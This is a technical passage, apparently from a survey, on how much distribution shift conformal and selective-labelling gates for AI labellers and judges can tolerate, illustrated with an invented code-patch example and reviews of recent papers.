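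Li and colleagues checked how well confidence tracks agreement with humans, using a measure that is 0 for a perfect ordering and about 0.5 for a random one. When GPT-OSS-120B chose directly among all the responses, the measure rose from about 0.11 with five candidates to about 0.30 with twenty. In each of the two steps, it stayed at or below 0.08 for the three judges they tabulate. The assumption therefore looks reasonable on their data. However, they calibrated and tested on random halves of the same datasets, so their test would not detect it if confidence stopped tracking agreement on unverifiable items.

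### The largest shift a gate can tolerate

We can work directly with accepted mistakes instead of coverage. From here on, α is the target error rate among accepted labels. Let e be the share of verifiable items that have a wrong label the gate accepts, and let a be the share of hard items whose label it accepts. The user can estimate e from the calibration items and can measure a without true labels by running the gate on the hard items and counting the labels it accepts.

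"Accepted and wrong" is an event, so if the two distributions are at most r apart in TV, its probability on hard items is at most e + r. Hence

error among accepted labels ≤ (e + r) / a,

and the target holds for every shift within the budget if

e + r ≤ α · a.

The largest r that meets this condition, called the break-even budget, is α · a − e. With two possible labels, r limits the same distance between scores as before.

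Even if the gate accepts none of a labeller's mistakes on verifiable items, the break-even budget is only α · a. For a 10% target, the budget is 0.10 if the gate accepts every label and 0.025 if it accepts a quarter of them. Nearly all the accuracy drops researchers have measured for AI judges imply distances of 0.20 or more.

A quick check needs no true labels either. Acceptance is an event too, so r cannot be smaller than the difference between the acceptance rates on the two piles. If the rate falls from p on verifiable items to a on hard ones, the condition can hold only if

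a ≥ (p + e) / (1 + α).

At a 10% target, the acceptance rate on hard items can therefore be at most one eleventh lower than the rate on verifiable items. A gate that accepts half of the verifiable items must accept at least 45.5% of the hard ones, and slightly more if it makes any mistakes. A lower rate is enough to rule out a TV guarantee without checking any labels on the hard items.

For KL, the break-even budget comes from the same two-coin calculation that gave the robust levels. It is the divergence between a coin with probability α · a and a coin with probability e:

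α·a · ln(α·a / e) + (1 − α·a) · ln((1 − α·a) / (1 − e)).

### Three tiers of confidence

Suppose the small model that labels code patches reports its confidence in three tiers, A, B and C. The numbers are again invented.

| Tier | Share of tested patches | Wrong labels in the tier, tested | Share of untested patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (most confident) | 50% | 1% | 25% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 35% |
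| C (least confident) | 20% | 32.5% | 40% |

Over all tested patches, 0.5% + 3% + 6.5% = 10% of the labels are wrong, as in the earlier versions of the example. The user wants at most 10% of the accepted labels to be wrong. Nobody knows the error rates on untested patches, but the user can see that the model is less confident there.

If the gate accepts tier A alone, e is 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.005 and a is 0.25. The target allows accepted mistakes on 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 of the untested patches, which leaves r = 0.020. But the tier shares alone put the two piles at a TV distance of at least

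½ (0.25 + 0.05 + 0.20) = 0.25,

more than twelve times the allowance. In KL the allowance is also about 0.020, and the tier shares imply a divergence of at least

0.25 · ln(0.25/0.50) + 0.35 · ln(0.35/0.30) + 0.40 · ln(0.40/0.20) = 0.158.

With chi-squared, the allowance is 0.040 and the minimum is 0.167. Accepting more tiers does not help.

| Accepted tiers | e | a | Largest TV allowed | Largest KL allowed |
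|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| A and B | 0.035 | 0.60 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| All | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum implied by the tier shares | | | 0.25 | 0.158 |

The next table shows what a budget guarantees if it is just large enough to include the observed tier shares. The last column gives the actual error if each tier's error rate is the same on untested patches as on tested ones.

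| Accepted tiers | Guaranteed error, TV budget 0.25 | Guaranteed error, KL budget 0.158 | Error if tier rates do not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no guarantee | 33% | 1% |
| A and B | 47.5% | 30% | 6.25% |
| All | 35% | 30% | 16.75% |

With the KL budget, the guaranteed error is about 30% whichever tiers the gate accepts. With the TV budget, it is lowest when the gate accepts every label. Neither budget gives a reason to withhold labels, although withholding tier C would cut the actual error from 16.75% to 6.25% if the tier rates held.

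The TV guarantee for tier A disappears because the bound allows accepted mistakes to rise by the full 0.25, from 0.5% to 25.5% of the untested patches, and the gate accepts only 25% of them. The user can see that half of tier A's share has moved to the other tiers. This change alone uses up the whole budget, yet the bound still allows the same amount of probability to go into confident mistakes. A single joint budget used this way is therefore uninformative here. Separate budgets for the change in tier shares and the change in error within tiers would avoid counting the visible change as possible mistakes.

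### Which numbers would leave a usable threshold

Bringing the tier shares closer together helps most, and it helps a KL guarantee sooner than a TV guarantee. In the table, the gate stays on tier A and the target stays at 10%.

| Untested shares, A/B/C | TV: minimum, allowed | KL: minimum, allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 25/35/40% | 0.25, 0.020 | 0.158, 0.020 |
| 37.5/32.5/30% | 0.125, 0.033 | 0.040, 0.044 |
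| 46/32/22% | 0.040, 0.041 | 0.003, 0.062 |

In the second row, the change in shares is half as large, and a KL budget that covers it just fits within the allowance. A TV guarantee still requires the two piles to be almost identical. In the third row, both guarantees are possible, but covering the shares leaves only 0.001 of the TV allowance for any change in the error rates, compared with most of the 0.062 KL allowance.

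Making the labeller more accurate helps only a little. With the original shares, the TV allowance for tier A can never exceed 0.025. The KL allowance grows as mistakes become rarer, but it reaches 0.158 only if the model is wrong on no more than about one in 30,000 tested tier-A patches. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence requires checking about 90,000 tier-A patches and finding no mistakes.

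The user could also accept a higher error rate. With a KL budget of 0.158, the lowest error target any of the three gates can guarantee is about 30%. Alternatively, the user could label a pool of mostly tested patches. If they make up at least 84% of the pool, its tier shares are close enough to those of the calibration set for a TV guarantee on tier A, but that guarantee applies only to the average over the pool.

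All these figures treat e as known. With five accepted mistakes in a sample of 1,000 tested patches, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on e is 0.0105. At that value, the TV allowance for tier A falls from 0.020 to 0.0145 and the KL allowance from 0.020 to 0.007.

### Gates that assume the two piles match

Several recent gates control the error among accepted labels without using a coverage bound. Their guarantees hold only if the calibration items resemble the target items.

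Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, built one for AI judges that compare two responses. The judge sees each pair in both orders, because many judges favour a particular position. Averaging the two probabilities for the same response gives one preference, and the closer this is to 50%, the more uncertain the verdict. The gate accepts verdicts whose uncertainty is below a threshold. If it accepts N calibration verdicts and W of them are wrong, the threshold is allowed when

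W − α · N ≤ −1,

and the rule picks the largest allowed threshold. At a 10% target, a threshold that accepts 100 calibration verdicts may let through at most nine mistakes, and no threshold is allowed unless it accepts at least ten.

Badshah and colleagues tested the rule on three sets of human preferences with four judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They divided 2,000 comparisons from each set equally between calibration and testing, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. At a 10% target, between 9.7% and 9.9% of the accepted verdicts were wrong.

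Their theorem states that the error among accepted verdicts is at most α if the calibration and test items are exchangeable, but the bound can fail even then. The −1 accounts for the largest loss a new item could add, but the argument is valid only if the threshold does not depend on which item is new. It does depend on this, because the rule chooses the threshold from all the other items. Suppose half of a judge's verdicts are wrong at every level of uncertainty. In about one calibration set in a thousand, the ten least uncertain verdicts will all be right by chance. The rule then accepts verdicts, and half of those it accepts on new items are wrong. When a calibration set has no allowed threshold, the rule accepts nothing, so such sets cannot lower the average error among accepted verdicts. The effect is probably small for a judge whose uncertainty is informative, as the experiments suggest.

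Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, avoid this weakness by allowing the whole guarantee to fail for a small share of calibration sets. For all the others, the error among accepted items is below its target and the acceptance rate is above a user-set floor. If no threshold achieves both, the method flags the request as infeasible. Without this floor, a gate could meet almost any error target by accepting almost nothing.

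A low floor also makes the error harder to bound, because few accepted items are left to estimate it from. With a standard method, the safety margin grows in proportion to 1 divided by the floor. Yu and Liu reduce that growth to 1 divided by the square root of the floor, so lowering the floor from 100% to 1% multiplies the margin by 10 instead of 100. They assume independent draws from one source and claim no robustness to shift.

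*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes Conformal Labeling, a gate that processes a whole batch of labels at once. It works in three steps.

1. Collect the calibration items that the model labelled wrongly. Suppose there are n₀ of them among n.
2. For each new label, compute the share of these mistakes that were less uncertain than the new label, with a small correction for sample size and ties. This is its p-value. A low value means that the model is more certain than it usually is when it is wrong.
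3. Accept all labels with a p-value up to t, for the largest t at which the estimated share of wrong labels among them is at most α.

The estimate in step 3 assumes that the new batch contains wrong labels at the same rate as the calibration set. If the batch has m labels, the expected number of wrong ones with a p-value up to t is m · t · (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1). Dividing this by the number of labels accepted gives the estimated error. Huang and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most α if all items are independent draws from one distribution. On the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, with a 5% target, 4.72% of the labels their method accepted were wrong, against 11.32% for the comparison method.

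They consider their assumption realistic because a user can draw the calibration set at random from the unlabelled data and have people label it. The user cannot do this for untested patches. In the earlier patch example, where wrong labels are 3.5 times as common in the untested pile, the gate would underestimate the accepted mistakes by that factor. In large samples, a 5% target would therefore produce an error of 17.5%, provided the gate accepted anything.

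Huang and colleagues describe their method as empirically robust to distribution shift, which their theorem does not cover. The error can stay near the target if the additional mistakes on shifted items have higher uncertainty, because the gate then withholds most of them, but it would let confident mistakes through.

In the tier example, with 1,000 tested patches, the rule from Badshah and colleagues allows tier A (500 labels, 5 wrong) and tiers A and B together (800 labels, 35 wrong), but not all three tiers (1,000 labels, 100 wrong). The gate would therefore accept 60% of the untested patches, and the user would be trusting those labels without testing them. The next table compares two possibilities for these patches.

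| | Tier rates unchanged | Tier rates higher |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in tiers A, B, C | 1%, 10%, 32.5% | 5%, 25%, 62.5% |
| Wrong labels overall | 16.75% | 35% |
| Error among accepted labels, tiers A and B | 6.25% | 16.7% |
| Error among accepted labels, tier A only | 1% | 5% |

The user has the same data in both cases. In the first, the gate easily meets its 10% target, even though its assumption is false. In the second, it misses the target by a wide margin, although a gate restricted to tier A would still have met it.

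### A test of robust gates with an acceptance floor

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, come closest to asking whether a robust threshold accepts enough labels to be useful. Their method uses labelled items from one distribution and unlabelled items from a second. It either certifies a threshold that keeps error below α and the acceptance rate above a floor on the second distribution, or certifies none. The paper is a preprint from August 2026, and most of its evidence is synthetic.

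The method assumes a covariate shift that makes no kind of item more than B times as common among target items as among calibration items. If nothing else is known about the shift, no valid method can be relied on to certify a threshold, even with unlimited data. Liu and colleagues prove this for a 50% error target, a 50% floor and any B of at least 2. They construct a case where a suitable threshold clears the floor by a wide margin, but any method that reliably certifies it would sometimes certify a bad threshold in another case.

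They therefore compare methods that use more information. One is given exactly how much more or less common each kind of item has become. Another divides the items into groups fixed in advance and estimates the change in each group's share. A third, the robust baseline, makes no estimate and certifies a threshold only if the error target holds for every possible change in the shares.

Liu and colleagues ran all of them in 1,024 synthetic settings, at least 1,000 times each, with a 20% error target. They also ran a simple rule that uses point estimates with no margin for error.

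| Method | Settings with at least one certificate | Broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in shares known exactly | 583 | none |
| Changes in shares estimated | 8 | none |
| Robust baseline | 0 | none |
| Point estimates without a margin | 1,024 | significantly too many in 662 settings |

The baseline's result supports the pessimistic reading of the tier example, but it concerns a different set of shifts. In the baseline, each group can become up to B times as common or as rare, with B between 2 and 5, while the error rate within each group stays fixed. These shifts can reach a TV of 1/3 for B = 2 and 2/3 for B = 5. The set is not an f-divergence ball, because it excludes every conditional shift, whereas a KL or TV ball of a similar size would also allow the error rate within a group to rise.

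Restricting the set in this way doesn't always lead to refusal. In the tier example, the tier shares change by factors between 0.5 and 2, so B = 2 is just large enough. No reweighting within that limit raises the combined error of tiers A and B above 7.4%, so, ignoring sampling error, the same kind of baseline would accept both. The score of 0 out of 1,024 therefore depends on the error rates and floors in those settings as well as on guarding against the worst case.

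In one setting with four groups, the method that was given the changes in shares certified a threshold every time with 16,384 items, while the method that estimated them needed 1,048,576. Liu and colleagues point out that the two methods also differ in other respects, so estimation alone accounts for at most a factor of 64 in the number of items. With 16 groups, the estimating method certified no threshold even with 1,048,576 items.

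More data did not help when the assumption about the groups was wrong. In another simulation, Liu and colleagues moved probability towards the more error-prone items within each group without changing the size of any group. The method could not detect this and kept certifying the same threshold. Those certificates were false, because the true error among accepted items had risen from 18.4% to 20.8%, past the 20% target. At the strongest setting, every certificate from the largest samples was false, while small samples produced no false certificates because the method was still too conservative to choose that threshold.

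### When refusing was the right answer

Liu and colleagues also tried their estimating method on real data. They calibrated it on SQuAD, a set of questions about short texts, and applied it to NewsQA, whose questions are about news articles. The method was meant to guarantee an error of at most 10% and an acceptance rate of at least 60%. With each of two language models as the labeller, it did not issue that guarantee in any of the 1,000 runs.

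The true answers, which the method never used, showed that no threshold could have met the guarantee. At 10% error, a threshold could accept at most about 5% of the answers from Llama-3-8B and 21% of those from the stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Even at 20% error, the share for DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose to only about 52%. The rule that relied on point estimates reported success in 99.9% of the runs with Llama-3-8B, but about 28% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

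The refusal here was correct and did not depend on excessive caution, but the method did look too cautious at lower acceptance rates. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with eleven variants of the groups and limits. In every variant, all 64 candidate thresholds failed the error test, including 49 that accepted too few answers to pass the floor test. A user satisfied with accepting a fifth of the answers would probably have received a refusal too, even though a threshold with about the right error seems to have existed.

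### How far the worst case can be from the real one

One objection is that real shifts are rarely the worst of their size, so a guarantee that covers every shift of a given size rejects gates that would have worked. Liu and colleagues prove that this can happen. In their constructed example, the gate accepts two groups, each a quarter of the items, with error rates of 10% and 28%. There is no shift, and the error among accepted labels is 19%, below the target of 20%. With B = 5, the robust baseline must also cover a distribution in which the better group is five times as rare and the worse one 3.4 times as common. The error under that distribution is 27%, so the baseline rejects the gate.

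An example built to separate two methods doesn't show how often real shifts are so much milder than the worst case. Experiments by Cauchois and colleagues offer some evidence that this happens, because a chi-squared budget of 0.01 restored coverage on several datasets with much larger measured shifts. But those experiments tested coverage, not the error among accepted labels.

The reply also leaves the user unable to tell which shift has occurred. For the untested patches, the joint TV distance between the piles is 0.25 if the tier rates are unchanged and 0.265 if they are higher. A gate on tiers A and B meets its target in the first case and has an error of 16.7% in the second, but a TV budget that includes the first case needs to grow by only 0.015 to include the second. KL separates the cases better, at 0.158 and 0.276, but both values are far above the 0.008 that this gate can tolerate.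 Most of either distance comes from the change in tier shares, which the user can already see. The change in tier rates, which makes the gate miss its target, adds comparatively little.

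## Which further assumptions make the bounds tighter?

A bound based on a divergence budget must hold for every distribution within a given distance, including many that a user could rule out by looking at the hard items. In the tier example, the model is visibly less confident on untested patches, and that change alone used up the whole joint budget. Further assumptions reduce the set of shifts the threshold must handle. They help only if they are true, and users can confirm few of them from the calibration items.

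### A budget for the invisible part only

Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, correct for the covariate part of a shift with weights and keep a divergence budget for the conditional part. The weight of an item with features x is the likelihood ratio

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x),

the factor by which such items are more common among hard items than among verifiable ones. If short patches make up 87.5% of the tested pile and 25% of the untested one, a short tested patch gets a weight of 0.25/0.875 = 0.29 and a long one gets 0.75/0.125 = 6. The procedure has four steps.

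1. Split the verifiable items into two halves. Fit the model on one half and compute nonconformity scores on the other. Split the hard items into two halves as well.
2. Train a classifier to tell verifiable items from hard ones by their features, using the fitting half of the verifiable items and one half of the hard ones. If it gives an item a probability p of being hard, the item's weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels.
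3. Choose a budget ρ for the conditional shift and compute the robust level L = g⁻¹(1 − α), as for a joint budget.
4. For each item in the other half of the hard pile, set the threshold at the L-quantile of the weighted calibration scores, placing the new item's own weight at infinity. Then swap the two halves of the hard pile and repeat.

None of this requires true labels for hard items. If the weights are exact and the conditional shift is within ρ for every kind of item, coverage on hard items is at least 1 − α. The proof applies the two-coin argument to each kind of item separately, then averages over the hard items. Because g is convex, the average coverage is at least g applied to the average coverage that the weighted threshold would achieve without a conditional shift, and that second average is at least L. The function g is also convex in β and ρ together, so the same proof works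 when the conditional divergence is within ρ only on average over the hard items.

When the weights are estimated, coverage can fall by up to g′(L) times the TV distance between the true mix of hard items and the mix that the estimated weights imply. Without a conditional budget, g′ is 1. With a KL budget of 0.144 and a 90% target, it is about 3.8, so an error of two points in the mix can lower guaranteed coverage by more than seven points. Ai and Ren's second version also estimates how the scores depend on the features. Its loss of coverage depends on the product of the two estimation errors, plus a term that shrinks as the samples grow, so one good estimate can make up for a poor one.

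Ai and Ren print the TV condition for this guarantee as α ≥ ρ/2, but under their definition of TV it should be α ≥ ρ.

### Tier A with its own budget

We can split the budget in the same way when working with accepted mistakes. The user can see that tier A shrinks from 50% of tested patches to 25% of untested ones, so that change needs no allowance. A gate on tier A fails only if the error within the tier rises from 1% to more than 10%. The corresponding conditional KL divergence is

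0.10 · ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.99) = 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144.

The table compares the largest shift each gate can tolerate at a 10% error target, if the conditional budget applies to every accepted tier.

| Accepted tiers | TV: joint, conditional | KL: joint, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020, 0.090 | 0.020, 0.144 |
| A and B | 0.025, 0.038 | 0.008, 0.012 |
| All | 0, none | 0, none |

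Users cannot accept all tiers because the error would be 16.75% even without a conditional shift. The gate on tier A alone tolerates about twelve times as much KL divergence as the gate on tiers A and B. A conditional budget therefore gives users a reason to withhold tier B, which the joint budget does not.

Suppose the error rates on untested patches are 5%, 25% and 62.5% in tiers A, B and C, the less favourable of the two cases considered earlier. The conditional KL divergences are then 0.041, 0.092 and 0.188. Tier A is well within its allowance. But a user who sets a single budget of 0.188 for every tier can guarantee only that the error in tier A is at most 11.8%, and would reject a gate that works. Setting a separate budget for each tier, or at least for each accepted tier, is better.

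These figures are for a known error rate of 1%. With five mistakes among 500 tested tier-A patches, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on that rate is about 2.1%. Using this bound instead of 1% reduces the KL allowance from 0.144 to about 0.08.

It is unclear whether real shifts stay within such an allowance. Six of the seven measured drops in judge accuracy imply a KL divergence above 0.144, but they were measured across whole groups of items and so include any visible change. Once we compare labels of equal confidence, most of the drop may disappear if the judge is less confident on the items it gets wrong, but none of it will if the judge is just as confident as before.

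The weights cannot reveal a new kind of mistake that the small model makes with high confidence. For example, projects without tests might contain a type of bug that the model always overlooks. Patches with that bug would enter tier A with ordinary features and high confidence, so the classifier could not detect them.

### The cost of poor overlap

Weighting works only if the calibration set contains enough items of each kind found among the harder target items. With weights of 0.29 and 6, the 1,000 tested patches carry about as much information as 219 equally weighted ones, because the 125 long patches hold three quarters of the total weight.

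The new item's own weight also matters, since it sits at infinity. The threshold is finite only if that weight is at most a share 1 − L of the total, which requires roughly

n ≥ w(x) · L/(1 − L).

At a robust level of 0.99, a short patch requires about 28 calibration items and a long one requires 594, compared with 99 without weights. If only 1% of tested patches were long, a long patch would have a weight of 75. The calibration set would then need about 7,400 items, and 1,000 tested patches would have an effective sample size of only about 18. If no tested patches were long, the weight would be infinite and the theorem would not apply.

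The largest estimated weights are the least stable. If the classifier's probability that an item is hard rises from 0.99 to 0.995, the item's weight rises from 99 to 199.

This rules out features such as "has tests", but length, programming language and the model's confidence are suitable. Adding features can make some of the invisible shift visible, but it also leaves fewer tested patches that resemble each untested patch.

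### What splitting the budget achieved

Ai and Ren simulated data with 50 inputs, 2,000 training items and 2,000 test items, and averaged over 100 runs with a 90% coverage target. They shifted the means of two inputs by 0.1, 0.5 or 0.8, which gives covariate KL divergences of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. For the conditional shift, they multiplied the probability of noise with an absolute value above 1.86 by 1.59, which gives a KL divergence of 0.01.

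Ordinary thresholds missed the 90% coverage target, and so did using weights alone. With a conditional budget of 0.01, both of Ai and Ren's methods covered almost exactly 90%, and coverage stayed reasonably close to the target as the budget grew. A joint budget made the intervals far too wide, and often infinite. For the largest covariate shift, the joint KL budget is 0.65, and a finite threshold would require about 17,000 calibration items, while the simulation had 1,000.

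The near-exact coverage is partly due to the design. The share of cases with noise beyond 1.86 rises from 6.3% to 10%, and the likelihood ratio is constant on each side of that value. For a 90% target, this is the worst shift with its divergence, so a milder conditional shift with the same divergence would have produced coverage above the target.

Three other tests used an 80% target and KL budgets of up to 0.04, which raises the level to about 90%.

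- For students in an educational experiment, the task was to predict outcomes under treatment for the untreated group. The outcomes were simulated from real data, and Ai and Ren hid two relevant features.
- For US census data, the model learned from New York whether a person earned more than $50,000 and predicted this for South Dakota.
- For a study of COVID-related headlines, the model learned from the original participants how willing people were to share them, then predicted this for participants in a replication.

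In all three, ordinary thresholds and weights alone gave less than 80% coverage, a joint budget gave far more than 80%, and the split budget came close to 80% over a wide range of ρ. The census task is the most relevant to a gate because it has two possible labels, so an overcautious threshold mostly produces sets containing both. However, the recorded features of people in New York and South Dakota overlap much more than those of checkable and uncheckable tasks might.

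### Small changes in every score

A Lévy-Prokhorov ball limits two kinds of change at once. Every score may move by up to ε, and a share r of the items may change arbitrarily. Setting ε to zero gives the TV ball. Aolaritei and colleagues show that the worst-case quantile is

Quantile(1 − α + r; P) + ε,

and that coverage at a threshold q is at least P(score ≤ q − ε) − r. With n calibration scores, their corrected threshold is the empirical quantile at level 1 − α + r + (2 + r − α)/n, plus ε.

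This ball suits shifts that change many scores slightly. For example, rounding confidence to whole percentages moves each score by at most 0.005, even though it can bring the TV distance close to 1. Setting ε = 0.005 and r = 0 is then enough, and the user adds 0.005 to the threshold. The ball also allows scores that never occur among verifiable items, which KL and chi-squared budgets exclude.

A small ε, however, accounts for little of a drop in accuracy. Suppose the small model labels two similar patches with 95% confidence and is right on one and wrong on the other. The true label's score is 0.05 on the first and 0.95 on the second. A small ε cannot cover this difference, so r has to. A small change in score can turn a right label into a wrong one only when the score is near 0.5. In the patch example, if the model labels 3% of tested patches correctly but with less than 55% confidence,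 allowing ε = 0.05 lowers the required r from 0.25 to 0.22, which is still more than twice the largest r that a 90% target allows.

Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on ImageNet. They added random noise to every pixel and replaced 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the test labels with wrong ones. Ordinary thresholds lost more coverage as the changes grew, while both the Lévy-Prokhorov and chi-squared thresholds kept coverage at or above the 90% target. The Lévy-Prokhorov prediction sets were clearly smaller than the chi-squared sets on MNIST and similar in size on ImageNet. The researchers set r to the known share of altered labels and tuned the chi-squared budget by hand for each setting.

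They also used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs with 182 classes, where the test images came from cameras in new places. They measured coverage over a grid of values for ε and r, and the pairs that reached 90% gave sets of about seven classes. This is a good result for a natural shift, but finding those pairs required the true labels of the test images. The result therefore shows that suitable parameters exist but doesn't show how to find them. The range of ε was also generous, because the score was the negative logarithm of the true label's probability and the largest ε, 2, lets that probability fall to about 14% of its former value.

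Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, strengthen the guarantee so that it holds for all but a small share η of calibration sets, instead of only on average. They set the level at

1 − α + r + √(ln(1/η)/(2n)).

With 1,000 items and η = 0.10, the last term is 0.034. At a 90% coverage target, that term reduces the largest r for which the threshold is finite from about 0.099 to 0.065.

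Long and colleagues tried this on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with artificial defects such as noise, blur and fog at five levels of severity. An ordinary threshold with a 90% target covered 87% of images with the mildest noise and 50% with the strongest. They chose ε = 0.002 and r = 0.02 so that Aolaritei and colleagues' threshold would reach its target at the mildest level. For mild motion blur, that threshold covered 90.7% on average, but only 74.5% of calibration sets reached 90%. With the stricter threshold, every calibration set reached 90%, and the median prediction set grew from 2.5 to 6.8 classes out of 1,000. For all three defects, the stronger guarantee held only at the two mildest levels.

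Another version replaced the square-root term with a fixed addition of 0.02 to the threshold. For mild motion blur, this pushed the threshold above 1 in 34% of trials. The scores cannot exceed 1, as in the patch example, so in those trials every prediction set contained every label and a gate would have accepted no weak labels.

### Bounds computed without hard labels

The 1-Wasserstein distance is the average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. For scores on a line, it equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. Correia and Louizos show that the coverage gap, averaged over every α from 0 to 1, is at most this distance times the highest density of the calibration scores. This bound can be useless when the labeller is confident, because its scores are concentrated in a narrow range. If half of them lie between 0 and 0.01, the highest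 density is at least 50, so a distance of only 0.02 makes the bound at least 100 percentage points.

Their version for unlabelled items uses the distributions of the lowest and highest possible scores as limits. With two labels, the lowest scores correspond to a model that is always right and the highest to one that is always wrong. In the patch example, if the model's confidence has the same distribution whether it is right or wrong and in both piles, this version allows an average gap of 50 points. The true average gap is 12.5 points, and it would be only 45 even if every label on the untested patches were wrong.

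Correia and Louizos weight the calibration scores to make the bound as small as possible, then use those weights to compute the threshold. In one variant, they replace the extreme distributions with two that are closer together, one with labels drawn from the model's own probabilities and the other with labels drawn at random. The true distribution is not guaranteed to lie between these two, but in their experiments it usually did.

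The table shows average coverage at a 90% target, with the average number of classes per set in brackets. Each experiment used 300 labelled calibration images and 300 unlabelled target images.

| Method | iWildCam | ImageNet-C, mildest | ImageNet-C, middle | ImageNet-C, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold | 79.6% (24) | 78.7% (3) | 58.7% (3) | 29.8% (3) |
| Learned likelihood ratios | 80.3% (26) | 84.0% (5) | 71.7% (13) | 48.2% (29) |
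| Lowest and highest scores | 85.2% (38) | 92.7% (18) | 89.4% (72) | 74.7% (151) |
| Model's and random labels | 88.2% (46) | 94.8% (29) | 93.5% (123) | 84.0% (266) |
| Calibration on labelled target images | 90.0% (52) | 89.8% (11) | 89.9% (80) | 89.7% (339) |

The new weights recover much of the lost coverage without any target labels, more than such a loose bound would suggest. Learned likelihood ratios do much worse, which suggests that such weights are hard to estimate when the calibration and target items differ greatly. Another method, which enlarges the prediction sets when the model is uncertain, reached 86.1% coverage at the highest severity, but only 31.2% when the class frequencies also changed.

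None of these coverage figures is guaranteed. Correia and Louizos advise checking first that a shift exists, because their weights can make coverage worse when the shift is small or absent. Corrupted photographs make a classifier noticeably less confident, but if a model is equally confident on easy and hard patches, the weights cannot reflect a drop in accuracy.

Xu and colleagues' Wasserstein-regularised conformal prediction (2025) bounds the coverage gap at each α. Correia and Louizos, who propose a competing method, object that the bound is the same at every α and therefore loose for most target coverage levels. They add that the method works in practice only if the test distribution is a mixture of several calibration distributions. If they are right, the method would not help with hard items unlike any that people can check.

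### Capping the increase in mistakes

A user can limit the largest change instead of the average change. In causal inference, researchers often assume that, among cases with the same observed features, no outcome becomes more than Γ times as common or as rare. For a gate on tier A, this caps the error at Γ times 1%, so the gate meets a 10% target if Γ is at most 10.

Applied to scores, the same assumption gives a simple robust level:

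L = 1 − α/Γ.

This is the multiplicative bound for contaminated calibration data with Γ in place of 1/(1 − ε). In the patch example, wrong answers become 3.5 times as common, so Γ = 3.5 and L = 0.971. That is exactly the level needed, and lower than the levels that KL and chi-squared budgets of the right size require. The calibration set needs at least Γ/α − 1 items, which is 34 here.

Ai and Ren note that this assumption can be too conservative, because a shift may be small on average but extreme for a few outcomes. In the earlier example of rare high scores, a 500-fold increase affects only 5% of hard items, but the assumption still requires Γ = 500 and a level of 0.9998. A TV budget requires a level of only 0.950.

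The measured error rates of AI judges give some idea of realistic values for Γ. In five of the seven comparisons, the relevant mistakes were between 2 and 5.3 times as common on the harder group. In the other two, which had the lowest starting rates (2.0% and 0.6%), they were 19 and 82 times as common. A limit of 10 is therefore doubtful for tier A, whose starting rate is 1%, although comparing only labels of equal confidence might lower these factors. If a kind of mistake never occurs among the checked items, no finite Γ is large enough.

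### Assuming that the shift follows difficulty

Another natural assumption is that the likelihood ratio rises with difficulty, so that harder kinds of items are more over-represented among the target items. When applied to scores, this assumption does not lower the threshold, because the worst distribution in an f-divergence ball already has a likelihood ratio that rises with the score.

The assumption helps when the labeller's error rate does not rise steadily with difficulty. Suppose tested patches fall into three equal groups, and the labeller is wrong on 2% of the easy ones, 20% of the medium ones and 8% of the hard ones, perhaps because the hardest patches tend to have obvious faults. Each group's share may at most double or halve. Without an ordering, the worst case doubles the medium group and halves the other two, for an error of 15%. If the ratio cannot fall as difficulty rises,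 the medium group cannot grow by a larger factor than the hard one. The worst case then multiplies both by 1.25 and halves the easy group, for an error of 12%.

AI judges could show such a pattern, since Zhou and colleagues found no clear link between a problem's difficulty and how well judges rejected wrong solutions.

One might also assume that the error rate rises with difficulty. For items harder than any that people have checked, this gives only a lower limit on the error rate. If the model is wrong on 32.5% of the hardest tested patches, it is wrong on at least 32.5% of harder patches, but the upper limit is still 100%.

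### Covering several groups and every mixture of them

A user who can divide the checked items into groups can protect against any change in the groups' shares, without estimating the change, by computing an ordinary conformal threshold for each group and keeping the highest. That threshold covers every mixture of the groups at the target rate.

Suppose the 1,000 tested patches consist of 600 easy ones with 3% wrong labels, 300 medium ones with 15% and 100 difficult ones with 37%, so that 10% of all labels are wrong. Suppose also that the model's confidence in its wrong labels is distributed the same way in all three groups. To cover 90% of the difficult patches, the threshold may miss only the most confident 27% of the mistakes. It then covers about 96% of the medium patches and 99% of the easy ones. This threshold is the 91st-lowest score among the 100 difficult patches.

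The guarantee does not extend to a harder, untested group. The probability of any event under a mixture is a weighted average of its probabilities in the groups, so no mixture of these three groups can have more than 37% wrong labels or include a kind of mistake absent from all three. If the model is wrong on half of the untested patches, the threshold covers 86.5% of those patches when the mistakes are no more confident than before, and as few as 50% when all the mistakes are more confident than the threshold allows.

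Groups are still useful because the user can measure the divergence budget from the hardest one. If half the labels on the target items are wrong, the KL divergence is 0.035 from the hardest group, where 37% are wrong, and 0.511 from the pooled data, where 10% are wrong. A 90% coverage target requires about 4,300 calibration items with a budget of 0.511. With a budget of 0.035, 100 difficult patches are enough, and the threshold is their 98th-lowest score. This assumes that the untested patches differ from the difficult ones only in how often the model is wrong. If they also contain a confident mistake that never occurs in any tested group, the KL divergence is infinite from both the hardest group and the pooled data.

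## How many checked labels from the hard side could replace the assumed budget?

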